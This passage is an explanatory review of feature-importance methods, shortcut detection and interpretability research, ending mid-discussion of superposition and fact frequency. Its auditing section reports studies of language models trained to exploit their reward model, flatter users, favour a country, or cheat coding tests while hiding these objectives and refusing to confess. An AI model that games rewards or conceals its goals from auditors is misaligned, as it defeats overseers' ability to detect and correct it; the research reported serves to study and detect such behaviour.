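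Conditional scores do distinguish the models at inputs where x1 and x2 differ. At (1, −1), the scores are (1.45, −0.45) for the first model and (0.98, −0.92) for the second. But at ρ = 0.9 the difference between x1 and x2 has a standard deviation of 0.45, so an input like (1, −1), where they differ by 2, would almost never appear in the data.

### Extrapolation

Marginal scores differ between the models because the method evaluates them on combinations of feature values that are rare or absent in the training data. If both features are normally distributed, x2 lies between 0.03 and 1.77 in about 95% of examples with x1 = 1. When the marginal method fills in x2 for one of these examples, about 55% of its draws fall outside that range. These draws cause no problem for a weighted sum, which applies the same formula to every input, but a more flexible model may give almost any output where it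 had no training data.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, identify this extrapolation as the main reason permutation importance misleads. Their example is a medical model that includes sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

They demonstrated the problem on simulated data with ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The target was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise, so the right ranking was known. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 examples in each simulation and averaged the rankings across simulations.

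When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for the linear models, forests and neural networks. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the ranking was still correct for the linear models, but for the forests and neural networks it placed those two above the three other features with the same weight, and often above the feature with weight 1.2. Permutation importance misranked features only when the features were correlated and the model was flexible, a combination that Hooker and Mentch describe as very common.

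In a second simulation, the researchers lowered the weights of the two correlated features to 0.8, so they should have ranked below the three features with weight 1. With few examples, even a weak correlation pushed them above those three. Larger samples removed this ranking error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

A simpler case shows how the error arises in a forest. Suppose that only x1 affects the target, and that x1 and x2 are nearly always both high or both low. A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and predicts the average target value of the training examples in each box. Few or no examples have x1 high and x2 low, so a box covering that corner must extend to where there are examples. In some trees it includes examples where both features are high, and in others examples where both are low. Changing x2 therefore changes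 the forest's prediction in that corner, and the importance score wrongly shows x2 affecting the target. Neural networks fail differently, in that the predictions of a hundred networks trained on data of this kind were similar where there were examples but varied widely elsewhere.

### Restricting the permutations

One remedy is to shuffle a feature only in ways that respect its relationship with the others. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose three versions:

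1. Convert every feature to a bell-shaped scale, predict the chosen feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert back.
2. Use the same conversion, but replace the feature with a *knockoff*, an artificial copy that has the same relationships with the other features.
3. Move each value only to the edges of a narrow interval around it, so that the new input stays close to a real one.

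They repeated Hooker and Mentch's simulation. The first two methods came close to the correct scores for linear models and neural networks, but their results for forests varied more. The third method was less successful. One of its two scores was far from the correct values, and the other ranked the correlated features as if they were independent.

Their study of house prices in Boston shows how large the errors can be. Of the three models they examined, a linear regression with interaction terms (products of pairs of features) had the best test results, explaining about 92% of the variance. Its ordinary permutation importance for ZN, a feature that records zoning for large plots, was about 220. The first restricted method reduced this to 0.72, but knockoffs reduced it only to 54. For one house with a predicted price of 6.0, in thousands of dollars, the marginal Shapley value of the local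 tax rate was 448. To calculate that value, the software ran the model on spliced inputs, and the model predicted a price of about −1,000 for one of them. The random forest's scores changed much less when the researchers restricted the permutations.

Restricted permutation also changes the score so that it measures only what a feature adds to the information in the others. In the simulation, the correct score for each of the two correlated features falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, although their weights stay the same. In the example with y = x1, redrawing x2 conditional on x1 leaves the joint distribution of x1, x2 and y unchanged. The loss cannot change, so x2 scores zero in every model, including the model (0, 1), which uses only x2. If x2 is a shortcut, the score would not reveal that this model depends on it entirely.

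### True to the model or true to the data?

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, the most widely used Shapley software, in 2017. They defined the scores conditionally but calculated them marginally, an approximation that would be exact if the features were independent. This led to a dispute over whether to correct the definition or the calculation.

Aas and colleagues wanted to correct the calculation so that v(S) is the best guess at the model's output given only the features in S. Under squared error, that guess is the model's average output conditional on those features. They argue that ignoring the dependence between features can make an explanation very wrong, even for a simple linear model.

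In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the marginal method should define feature relevance. They distinguish the real-world properties of a person or object from the model's inputs. The properties may influence one another, but the inputs affect only the output. To measure an input's effect, one should therefore change it and leave the others alone, as the marginal method does. In their example, two binary features always agree and the model uses only the first, yet the conditional method divides the credit equally between them.

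Rozenfeld also favours the marginal method. He argues that the conditional calculation treats correlation as causation, because it takes whichever of x1 and x2 comes first to be a cause of the other, then averages over the two orders. He regards extrapolation as a practical problem that better data or models can reduce.

The best argument for conditional scores is that they can reveal discrimination that marginal scores miss. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the entry for sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, and its conditional scores were similar, but its marginal score for sex was zero. A company could use this method to hide a bias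 from anyone who checks only marginal scores, because a network can often reconstruct sex from other entries.

Both sets of scores are accurate for what they measure. The second network no longer responds to the entry for sex, but it still gives nearly everyone the same prediction as the first. Frye and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs on the data always get identical conditional scores. This property is useful for studying who receives which prediction, but it is a drawback for predicting what will happen when a correlation no longer holds, because the models (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have identical scores at ρ = 1.

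Frye and colleagues also tested whether the scores could explain why a detector had flagged an outlier. Each example had 20 features that normally agreed, and in each outlier the first five disagreed with the rest. A correct explanation had to give those five the highest scores. Marginal explanations failed this test about a quarter of the time with minimal noise, and two-thirds of the time with the most noise. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The marginal method splices examples together, and the detector flagged many of the spliced inputs as outliers too.

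Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. Marginal scores are "true to the model", because they give credit only to features the model uses. Conditional scores are "true to the data", because they share credit among features that carry the same information. The researchers tested each use:

- **Loans.** A model predicted which borrowers would default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by their scores and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking.
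- **Genes.** Using real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then trained a type of linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

Neither result alone could show which method is better, because each test favours the method that won it. In a linear model, the marginal score is exactly the amount by which the output changes when a feature is set to its average. Janzing and colleagues' numerical tests treat that amount as the correct answer, so they favour marginal scores too. In the gene test, sharing credit among correlated genes helps because the model may have picked the wrong one. The researchers got a similar benefit by training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes and then using marginal scores. Training that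 model took seconds, while estimating the conditional scores took six hours.

The division by purpose seems right, and it favors marginal scores for predicting how a model will behave after a correlation breaks. The unfamiliar inputs can then occur in practice, so an extreme prediction is a warning about the model rather than an error of the method. This holds only for combinations that could occur, which excludes pregnant men but includes a diseased patient from a hospital that had few of them, where the model's response matters a great deal.

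A third position is that the scores should depend on why the features are correlated. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), they match the marginal scores if a common cause makes two features correlated, and the conditional scores if each feature influences the other. This would resolve many disagreements, but users have to know what causes what, and they usually do not. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between marginal and conditional scores as a source of controversy.

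### Why both methods need the training data

The conditional scores of a fixed model depend on the correlation in the data. For the model (1, 0) and the input (1, 1), they are (1 − ρ/2, ρ/2), which is (1, 0) at ρ = 0, (0.75, 0.25) at ρ = 0.5 and (0.55, 0.45) at ρ = 0.9. An auditor who estimated ρ from another hospital's patients would get a different explanation of the same prediction.

Estimating the conditional distributions is hard even with the right data. In a later survey, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. A dataset may contain nobody else of exactly that height, and so no matching cases to average. Researchers can instead average over people of similar height, assume a bell-shaped distribution, or train a second model to fill in the missing values. Each choice adds error,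 and outside artificial examples nobody knows the true distribution well enough to measure that error.

Partly for this reason, nearly all Shapley software calculates marginal scores, according to a review by Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) for *shapr*, their own package for conditional scores. Marginal scores need only a sample of ordinary examples to supply replacement values. But the scores alone do not show which of the spliced inputs resemble the training data. The input (1, −1) is unremarkable if ρ was 0 in training and extremely rare if ρ was 0.9. The tax score of 448 was obviously absurd because it was so far from any real house price. A score of 4 based on the same kind of extrapolation would have looked plausible, and only a comparison with the training data could have revealed the extrapolation.

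### Grouping features and refitting the model

Analysts often make the problem worse by including as many features as they can. Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) warn in *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* that this may improve predictions but ruin the interpretation. In their simulations, correlation between features also increased the bias and variance of the predictions.

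One response is to score correlated features together. Aas and colleagues propose combining the Shapley values of dependent features, and *groupShapley* (2021) calculates Shapley values for whole groups. If x1 and x2 form one group, its score at the input (1, 1) is 1 for all three models in the table, with either the marginal or the conditional method. Grouping therefore removes the disagreement between the methods, but it also hides whether a model uses the core feature or its bystander.

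Permutation importance can also be computed for a group by shuffling its features together, so that each pair of values stays intact. The group then scores 2.00 for the model (1, 0) and 1.91 for (0.526, 0.474). The separate scores for the second model add up to only 1.01, because shuffling one feature leaves the other unchanged for the model to use. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend examining pairs jointly, since no set of single-feature scores contains this information. Grouping prevents extrapolation within the group, but shuffling can still create impossible inputs if the group is correlated with other features. Choosing the groups also requires knowing the correlations.

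*Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) combines the features in a block into one weighted average and scores its relationship with the output, which avoids artificial inputs. However, the numerator of the published formula depends only on the gap between the block's average and the output's average. Both averages are 0 in the two-feature example, so the block would score 0 for every model.

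The other response is to train a new model without the feature. If the new model predicts nearly as well, the feature wasn't necessary. This avoids extrapolation because each model makes predictions only on inputs like its training data. Hooker and Mentch tried a variant on hourly bicycle rental data, shuffling the feature before retraining instead of deleting it. Temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant after retraining, presumably because other features carried much of the same information.

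Refitting measures how useful a feature is to a learning procedure, not how much a particular model relies on it. In the two-feature example, the best linear model without x1 has a mean squared error of 0.19, and the best one without x2 has zero error. These figures are the same whether the original model used x1, x2 or both. Refitting also makes close substitutes look unimportant, because each can replace the other. At ρ = 1, removing either feature alone does not increase the error, although removing both would leave the model with no information.

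The amount of computing depends on how many combinations of features are tested. Removing each feature in turn requires training one new model per feature, which may be practical for a small forest but not for a large neural network. A full Shapley calculation by refitting requires a model for every subset, which means more than a million models for 20 features. Frye and colleagues did this with ten yes-or-no features from a survey of drug use, training 1,024 forests to predict whether people had taken LSD. The resulting scores agreed with the conditional scores of a single forest trained on all ten features, as theory predicts for a model that has learned the data well.

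## Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

Importance scores for tabular data cover a fixed list of named features, so an analyst can at least see every candidate shortcut. Images and text come with no such list, so the investigator has to notice something odd in an explanation and work out what it is. Some well-known successes suggest this is possible, but in many of them the investigators already knew what they were looking for.

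### Wolves, snow and source tags

In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, an attribution method that hides random patches of an image and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. When they applied it to a classifier that separated wolves from huskies, LIME highlighted the snow in the background. They had created this fault deliberately by choosing training photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. Most of the students who saw the explanations picked out the snow, which is a large and familiar feature.

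In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They computed attribution maps for many photographs and had a program group similar maps, so that a person could inspect a few clusters instead of thousands of maps. One cluster showed that a classifier recognised horses by a source tag, a line of text printed on some of the pictures. Nobody had to suspect the shortcut beforehand, but the photographs had to contain the tag, and a person had to be able to recognise the shortcut on sight.

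### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, tested what happens without these advantages. They trained networks on three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task they altered the training images of one class, for example by adding a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The other two shortcuts were vertical stripes and a blurred background.

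To check that a network relied on the shortcut, they took images without it that the network had placed in other classes, added it, and counted how many moved:

spurious score = share of these images that the network now assigns to the altered class

If adding the tag to 200 X-rays moved 180 of them into the pre-puberty class, the score would be 0.9. The researchers compared "spurious models", which scored above 0.85, with "normal models", which scored below 0.1 for every shortcut and every class. They used three measures:

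- The *known-signal measure* takes an image with the shortcut and compares the spurious model's explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the shortcut. High values are good.
- The *cause-for-concern measure* compares the two models' explanations of ordinary images. High values are bad, because an investigator who has only ordinary images would see nothing unusual.
- The *false-alarm measure* compares the two models' explanations of images with the shortcut. High values are bad, because a normal model would then look like a spurious one. A variant compares the normal model's explanation with the ideal one.

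The values for attribution maps are similarities between images. The researchers counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range over the three tasks and lists guided backpropagation, which behaved differently, separately from the other three attribution methods.

| Measure | Tag: three methods | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: three methods | Blur: guided backpropagation |
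|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Cause for concern | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| False alarm | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |
| Normal model against ideal map | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 | – | – |

The maps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they largely missed the blur. They also highlighted the tag for models that didn't use it. On the dog pictures, a normal model's plain gradient map matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than the spurious model's did (0.71), so a highlighted tag was little evidence that a model relied on it.

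The same thing can happen with sound. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes planting coughs in recordings of emotional speech. Explanations of a model trained on these recordings located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. In the example the paper shows, however, a model trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some weight, probably because its training data contained very few coughs and it had to extrapolate.

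Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that the maps don't reveal a shortcut to an investigator who has only ordinary images. The values for guided backpropagation support this conclusion. The values for the other three methods, 0.32 to 0.42, indicate weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the two models' maps did differ. This difference is hard to interpret because maps from two normal models trained from different starting weights would also differ somewhat, and none of the measures compares two such models. An investigator in a hospital would have no normal model to compare with anyway.

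The results for the other two kinds of explanation are easier to interpret. The concept test, TCAV, measures how a class score changes when the activations move towards a concept that the investigator has defined with example images. For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions that a radiologist would inspect. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripe as a concept, TCAV detected the model's reliance on it, but it detected reliance on the blur less reliably. When they tested only the ordinary concepts, the two models' scores did not differ significantly. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the maps.

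Influence ranking orders the training images by their estimated effect on the model's loss for one test image. When the test image contained the shortcut, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it for spurious models than for normal ones. But the investigator has to choose such a test image to see this. A common check on these rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class. This share was higher for spurious models than for normal ones, so the check could be falsely reassuring.

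Adebayo and colleagues also tried to avoid naming the concepts by cutting images into segments and treating recurring segments as concepts. This isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripe or the blur.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group knew about the possible shortcuts and the other did not. About half of all participants had trained a machine learning model before. The table gives the median ratings.

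| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper's main result is discouraging, since only people who both knew about the possible shortcuts and saw concept scores rejected the spurious model.

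The results for people who had not been told about shortcuts are slightly better than the headline result suggests. Maps and concept scores lowered their median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, while their rating of the normal model stayed at 4. They may have noticed that something was wrong without being sure enough to reject the model. Influential training images lowered both ratings equally, so they didn't help people tell the models apart. I would not put much weight on one-point differences, however, since people who were told about shortcuts but saw no explanation rated the spurious model above the normal one.

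### Is the information there but invisible?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations might contain evidence of a shortcut that people fail to see. They also objected to the measures because a high similarity score can mean very little. In a toy task, attribution maps of random noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, compared with 1.000 for perfect maps.

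They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each planted shortcut (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could identify which explanations from the remaining 60 came from spurious networks. Its accuracy is the *explainer divergence score*, and guessing gives 50%. The "unrelated images" in the table contain no shortcut and belong to classes that the shortcut did not mark.

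| Explanation | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unrelated images | Solid shapes, all images | Solid shapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 72–83% | 59–69% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 71–86% | 68–87% | 62–84% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 58–65% | 57–72% | 56–64% |

The classifier was almost always right even for unrelated images, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the maps of solid shapes that revealed the shortcut.

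This shows that explanations of ordinary images can contain traces of a shortcut, but it is much less useful to an investigator with a single suspect model. The classifier was trained on 140 networks labelled with the right answer, all made with the same task and the same planted shortcut. Someone who could assemble that collection would already know what to look for. A more realistic test would train the classifier on networks that rely on squares and stripes, then check whether it can identify one that relies on noise. Until a test like that succeeds, Adebayo and colleagues' practical warning still applies.

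A small example shows why such traces can't be guaranteed. Suppose a model gives each scan the score

s + 10 × max(0, t − ½)

where s measures the signs of disease and t is 1 if the scan has a tag and 0 if it does not. On every scan without a tag, the output and its gradient are exactly those of a model that uses s alone. On a scan with a tag, the score jumps by 5. No gradient map of an untagged scan could reveal this.

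Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the functions that fit the prediction to a less complex set. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP scores are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Both are informative if the model is known to be simple enough, for instance a shallow tree. Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, which is presumably why Cardozo and colleagues found traces, but an investigator rarely knows how simple a network is.

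### Letting software propose the suspects

If explanations are useful only once people suspect a particular shortcut, software might suggest candidates. According to *SpurLens* (2025), an earlier search that relied on human review found no spurious cue for nearly two-thirds of the classes in ImageNet. SpurLens uses an object detector to sort images by how clearly they show a candidate object, then measures how much better a model recognises the target when that object is present. *UNMASK* (2026) does something similar for text, using a language model to read training examples without their labels, propose surface patterns, and write a true-or-false test for each one, so that later steps can check the pattern mechanically.

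Other methods start from the model but still depend on outside knowledge. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for concepts that a vision model relies on but that rarely occur with the class in an unbiased setting, which requires some idea of what an unbiased setting contains. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the change in a model's weights during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) reveals the direction of a spurious factor, but a person still has to judge whether the factor is spurious.

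Searching the training data can also give the first sign of an unsuspected shortcut. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a search for spurious correlations in the post-training data for Tulu 3, a language model. The search revealed a specific behaviour that the model had learned.

### Auditing games

The search is harder with language models, because the fault may be a tendency that appears only in certain conversations. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted would score highly with its reward model, the program that rates answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then looked for it.

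*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, data searches and probing the model's behaviour. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model. This suggests that access matters, but because the fourth team lacked both weights and data, the game cannot show which made the difference.

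Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) adds some evidence from a replay with AI agents. The agents could chat with the same model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools, and they found the objective in 13% of runs. They tended to fixate on early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to success. It developed the agents on the same model, so the success rates may not carry over to others. Agents with a newer tool that turns activations into sentences have since found the cause of this model's behaviour without the training data.

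### Tools without the data

Later benchmarks have compared many more models and tools, but they don't give the auditor the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's behaviour.

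With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. In that tool, a helper model wrote many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models and hurt on others, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

The best tools may have worked partly by recovering some of the missing training data. Text completion succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents, which had been trained to produce such text. Another tool made the target write the user's side of a conversation. With this tool, a target that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers invented users who worked at Anthropic, which Sheshadri and colleagues describe as the model revealing its training distribution. On models trained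 on conversations and then more thoroughly trained not to confess, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Finding relevant evidence was also easier than recognising what it meant. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The sparse autoencoder displayed latents about competitive programming's input and output formats, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

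Attribution did better when the auditor had a list of candidates. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the models had not been trained to explain themselves, the agent was right 75.0% of the time without tools, 79.7% with the best attribution method and 74.9% with a sparse autoencoder. Attribution scores separated the fields in the rule from the rest with an AUC above 0.79, while the autoencoder's scores were at chance. Most of the other tools' scores depended more on which field was being scored than on whether the model used it.

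All these models had planted behaviours, and planting them can affect the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that 80 of the Pando models had lost some of their general ability to chat. When they retrained these models by a gentler method, the more a model's general abilities recovered, the more one tool for reading its activations improved at revealing the rule. They saw a similar pattern in medical models with planted shortcuts, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. Some of the tools' poor results may therefore come from damaged models.

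Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours that language models already had instead of planting them, such as a coding error caused by misleading parameter names. For each behaviour, they edited the prompt and sampled the model again to see whether the behaviour changed. Other AI agents then had to predict the results. Agents with any of three tools for reading activations, including a sparse autoencoder, did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

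The tools' outputs almost always described both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them, so the agents had to guess the cause from what appeared together. Karvonen and colleagues note that these behaviours were simpler than the ones Anthropic usually investigates with such tools, and still consider the tools useful for suggesting hypotheses. To test a causal claim, they recommend changing the prompt or the activations and observing what the model does, although designing a change that isolates one cause is often difficult.

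## How does the training data shape the features inside a network?

Tools that read activations can find only the features that training has produced. Which features a network represents, and how much their directions overlap, depends partly on how often the matching properties occur in the training data and which other properties they occur with. These effects are clearest in small networks, where researchers can choose the features in advance, but experiments on language models have found related effects.

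### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input into a narrower layer and then tries to reconstruct it. The input f is a list of d numbers, one for each feature. The network multiplies it by a matrix W to get m activations, where m is smaller than d, and then uses the same matrix in reverse:

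reconstruction = ReLU(WᵀW f + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Column i of W, written w_i, is the direction of feature i.

In the main experiments, the features were independent of each other and usually absent. Each was 0 with a fixed probability, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues chose rare features because most properties are rare in natural data. For example, few places in a photograph contain a dog's head, and few words refer to any one person. The researchers also weighted errors on some features more heavily than errors on others.

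"Toy Models of Superposition" trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example that shows why rare features can share a dimension more easily. Two yes-or-no features share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1, so the activation is h = f1 − f2. The network recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both outputs are correct unless the features occur together, in which case they cancel and both outputs are zero. If each feature independently occurs in 5% of inputs, both occur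 in only 0.25%, and the outputs explain about 95% of each feature's variance.

### What correlation changes

Now suppose the two features have a correlation of 0.9. They occur together in 4.5% of inputs, so they cancel in most inputs where either is present. The network would do better by giving both the same direction, with a weight of 1/√2 each. Its reconstruction of each feature is then the average of the two, which is correct whenever the two have the same value. The table shows how much of each feature's variance the two arrangements explain.

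| Correlation | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 95% |

When two features share a direction and only one is present, the network outputs half of each, so the output doesn't show which one was present. The network has stored the sum of the features but not their difference, which is also the part that gradient descent was slow to learn in the linear example with x1 and x2.

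Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of features that were always present or absent together but had independent values. With two pairs in two dimensions, the networks put the members of each pair at right angles, but with three pairs they put them side by side. As the features became more common, each pair merged into a single direction. None had merged when each feature was present in up to about 5% of inputs, and all three had merged by about 25%. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions.

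### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

Correlations in real text are more complex than pairs, because a word is correlated with hundreds of others to different degrees. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of autoencoder on data with this structure. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the" and "of". Each of the about 1.6 million training samples covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and consists of 10,000 ones and zeros, which record whether each word appears. Because every feature is a known word, the researchers could compare the network's directions with the exact statistics of the data.

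They split the reconstruction of each word into two parts:

reconstruction of word i = ReLU( ‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i )

The first term is the *signal*, which comes from the word itself. The sum is the *interference*, which comes from the other words present, each in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with w_i.

Interference can help reconstruction, although earlier work mostly treated it as noise that the network has to keep small or remove with the ReLU. In the example with a shared direction, both coefficients are ½, so when both features are present, the signal and the interference each contribute ½ and the reconstruction is exact. Prieto and colleagues call this *constructive interference*. If the data vary in no more than m independent ways, a network with m dimensions can reconstruct them perfectly without a ReLU. The interference on each feature (measured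 from its average) is then (1 − ‖w_i‖²) f_i, which is the difference between f_i and the signal. Text comes close to having this limited variation because words on the same topic tend to appear together.

Constructive interference also requires smaller weights. To store features separately and filter out the interference, a network needs each of the d directions to have a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to about d. In the constructive solution, WᵀW is a projection onto m dimensions. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the directions and add up to m, so the squared weights add up to only m. The totals are 2 and 1 in the two-feature example, and would be about 10,000 and 1,000 for 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions. *Weight decay*, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, therefore favours constructive interference, as does a narrow layer.

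The trained networks fit this account. With 200 dimensions, the directions of related words formed clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the representations of the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. Wikipedia passages that mention January mention February and December more often than August, and an analysis of the word counts alone gave the same circle. The representation of "Christmas" lay in the direction of "December", so a passage containing "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". In a passage that listed every month, the months' contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled, so the network did not wrongly reconstruct it.

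A network can also combine constructive interference with filtering. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the reconstruction explained over half the variance in ordinary passages but almost none when the word appeared alone. Other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it. In passages with similar vocabulary but no "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. The drawback is that the network largely misses the word in an unusual context. This resembles a shortcut, since the network detects a word by relying on the other words that usually appear with it.

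The researchers found similar clusters and circles in a second text collection and in a two-layer transformer, the kind of network used for language models. The transformer had to list the words that had appeared so far, a task that also rewards compact storage. Ordinary language models predict the next word instead, so there is still only indirect evidence that their clusters and circles have the same cause.

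### Do separately trained networks agree?

If the data determine the arrangement, networks that start from different random weights should end up with similar ones. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with small classifiers that had to fit seven classes into two dimensions. They compared 45 pairs of networks for each of three kinds of data:

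- With independent inputs, the arrangements varied widely from one network to the next.
- With inputs correlated in pairs, the networks put partners at right angles but arranged the rest differently.
- With correlations running in a cycle through all the classes, the networks produced almost the same arrangement, apart from rotation.

They also trained image classifiers on four standard datasets, five times each, and measured how much the directions for different classes overlapped. The overlaps correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 between runs, and similar classes, such as cats and dogs, lay closer together. They did not vary the correlations in the data in these experiments, so the results show that the arrangement is repeatable but not what causes it. The results also cover only the directions for the final answers, which training sets directly through the labels.

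When different networks learn the same features, that is weak evidence that the features are the right ones. If cows usually appear on grass in the training data, networks trained on that data would all learn a merged direction for cows and grass just as readily as separate ones.

### How often does a fact have to appear?

How often a feature occurs in the training data affects how a network represents it, as does its correlation with other features. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in a pentagon more common, the other four moved away from it. When they made it about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it.

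In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in three language models whose training text is public: OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They studied about two dozen kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or the instrument a musician plays. For each kind, they used eight examples to estimate one linear map from the model's representation of the subject (Miles Davis) to its representation of the answer (trumpet).

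To test a map, they used it to edit one subject's representation, trying to make the model give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The map's *causality* score is the share of edits that succeeded. They then counted how often each subject and answer appeared in the same training sequence. For the OLMo models, this meant searching about 2 trillion tokens.

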